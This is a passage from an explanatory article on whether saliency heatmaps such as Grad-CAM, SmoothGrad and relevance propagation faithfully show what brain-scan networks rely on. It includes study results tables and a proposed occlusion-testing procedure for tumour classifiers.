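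Heatmap energy is a poor guide to how much these networks need the background. The networks did little better than guessing when only the background was visible, and removing it barely lowered their accuracy. Swin-V2-S has almost no heatmap energy near the border, yet it did best on the background alone.

One likely reason is that the patches in a vision transformer exchange information in every layer. By the last layers, where Asare computed the maps, the values stored at a border patch may include information from the tumour. Grad-CAM shows where those values are in the grid but does not trace them back to the pixels they came from.

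The disagreement shows that a third of a map's energy cannot be read as a third of the evidence behind an answer. The shares in a heatmap always add up to 100%, even if the output barely depends on any single region, whereas removing a region may have no effect. The disagreement doesn't show that the networks recognise tumours, since more than 90% of the occlusion energy fell outside the tumour in all six. Nor does it prove that they ignore the background when the head is visible, because an image without a head is very unlike their training data.

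Asare's maps passed a common sanity check. When he replaced the networks' trained weights with random ones, starting from the output, the maps changed substantially. This means the maps depend on what the networks learned, but the check cannot show whether the highlights are in the right place.

### Heatmaps tested on targets with a known location

Nobody knows in advance what a tumour classifier uses, so it is hard to prove that its heatmap is wrong. Siegel and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing ten anatomical measures for the network to predict, such as the volume of the left hippocampus. They used scans of about 45,000 people from UK Biobank, a large British health study.

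The raw volume would not work as a target, because it varies with head size and age, and a network could estimate it from the ventricles. Siegel and colleagues therefore took the measures of other brain regions, left out everything related to the hippocampus, and condensed the rest into principal components, which are patterns of variation that many regions share. They then subtracted whatever these components could predict:

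corrected volume = measured volume − volume predicted from the components

They chose the number of components by eye, adding more until most of the voxels that correlated with the corrected measure were in the right place.

To check whether the rest of the scan still contained the information, the researchers set each region to zero in every scan and trained new networks. The variance explained fell to 4% or less for nine of the ten targets (from 88% to 3% for the caudate nucleus, for example), but it was still 31% for the brain stem. A map for the brain stem could therefore highlight the surroundings and still be right. The paper is inconsistent about how much tissue the researchers removed around each region, giving the margin as 2 millimetres in some passages and 20 in others.

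The table covers eight targets and leaves out the brain stem and the ventricles. A target counts as "found" if it was among the three regions most highlighted in the map. A false highlight is a highlight that lies more than 2 centimetres from the target and exceeds the 99th percentile of the map's values in and around the target. The ranges cover four versions of relevance propagation.

| Target | Grad-CAM found it | SmoothGrad found it | False highlights, relevance propagation | False highlights, SmoothGrad |
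|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pallidum, brightness | 71% | 99% | 11–45% | 1% |
| Putamen, brightness | 0% | 99% | 26–48% | 1% |
| Caudate, volume | 84% | 100% | 29–59% | 0% |
| Hippocampus, volume | 6% | 99% | 41–72% | 0% |
| Short insular gyrus, thickness | 0% | 99% | 86–99% | 4% |
| Postcentral gyrus, thickness | 14% | 100% | 63–86% | 22% |
| Orbital gyrus, area | 68% | 99% | 23–35% | 5% |
| Gyrus rectus, area | 61% | 99% | 8–22% | 2% |

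SmoothGrad, a simpler method, adds random noise to the scan, calculates how sensitive the output is to each voxel, and averages the result over 20 repetitions.

On ordinary photographs the ranking reversed, with Grad-CAM and relevance propagation ahead of SmoothGrad. Siegel and colleagues therefore attribute these two methods' weaker results on brain scans to their being designed for photographs, where the target is usually a large object with sharp edges. A method equivalent to the basic relevance rule also performed well on the brain scans, which suggests that the modified rules cause the weaker results.

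However, some of the highlights counted as false may mark regions the network does use. A network that predicts hippocampal volume corrected for the rest of the brain has to estimate the rest of the brain too. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that maps should give priority to regions directly related to the target. The need to estimate the rest of the brain also does little to explain why Grad-CAM so often failed to highlight the target at all.

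SmoothGrad's success may not carry over to tumour classifiers. A bright tumour on a single slice resembles an object in a photograph more than a slight difference in cortical thickness does. Siegel and colleagues also tested only convolutional networks.

### Using a heatmap to choose what to remove

Heatmaps can also contradict each other. Siegel and colleagues compared heatmaps for a network that predicts age from brain scans, using 142 people with multiple sclerosis and matched healthy people. In the Grad-CAM and relevance propagation maps, the ventricles contributed more to high age predictions in the patients than in the healthy people, but in the SmoothGrad maps they contributed less. Filling in the ventricles, and a control region of similar size, would test these conflicting findings directly.

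More generally, a heatmap is useful for finding regions worth removing. Han and Kim used heatmaps this way on heart ultrasound, and the brain-edge highlights in Tinauer and colleagues' early maps preceded their test of the outline. For a tumour classifier, the procedure could be:

1. Choose the heatmap method, the class score and the size of the region before looking at any results.
2. Compute the map on the intact image and mark its most highlighted connected area, for example 2% of the head.
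3. Remove that area. Separately, remove an area of the same size and shape from a part of the head where the map is low, with the same fill and a similar total change in pixel values.
4. Compare the two changes in the class score, using a threshold set in advance for what counts as large.

If the heatmaps suggest one anatomical region for all patients, such as the base of the skull, the experimenter should choose that region using one group of patients and test it on another.

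| Highlighted area removed | Control area removed | Likely meaning | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large change | Little change | The network depends on something in the highlighted area | Change one property of the area at a time, starting with brightness |
| Large change | Large change | The holes disturb the network, or both areas matter | Try a less conspicuous fill and several control positions |
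| Little change | Little change | The map is misleading, or other regions supply the same information | Remove the area together with other regions |
| Little change | Large change | The map missed an area that matters, or the control hole is unusually disruptive | Test the control area as a new candidate, with a control of its own |

Counting the images in each row helps because an average can hide that a network depends on the highlighted area in only a few patients.

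When neither removal has much effect, researchers have to rule out redundancy before dismissing the map. Redundancy is less likely for Asare's border highlights because the three transformers had near-chance accuracy on the background alone.

A large change in the output when the highlighted area alone is removed is the easiest result to overinterpret, because the network may be using only the area's brightness. If the area is a tumour, the dimming test described earlier can check this.
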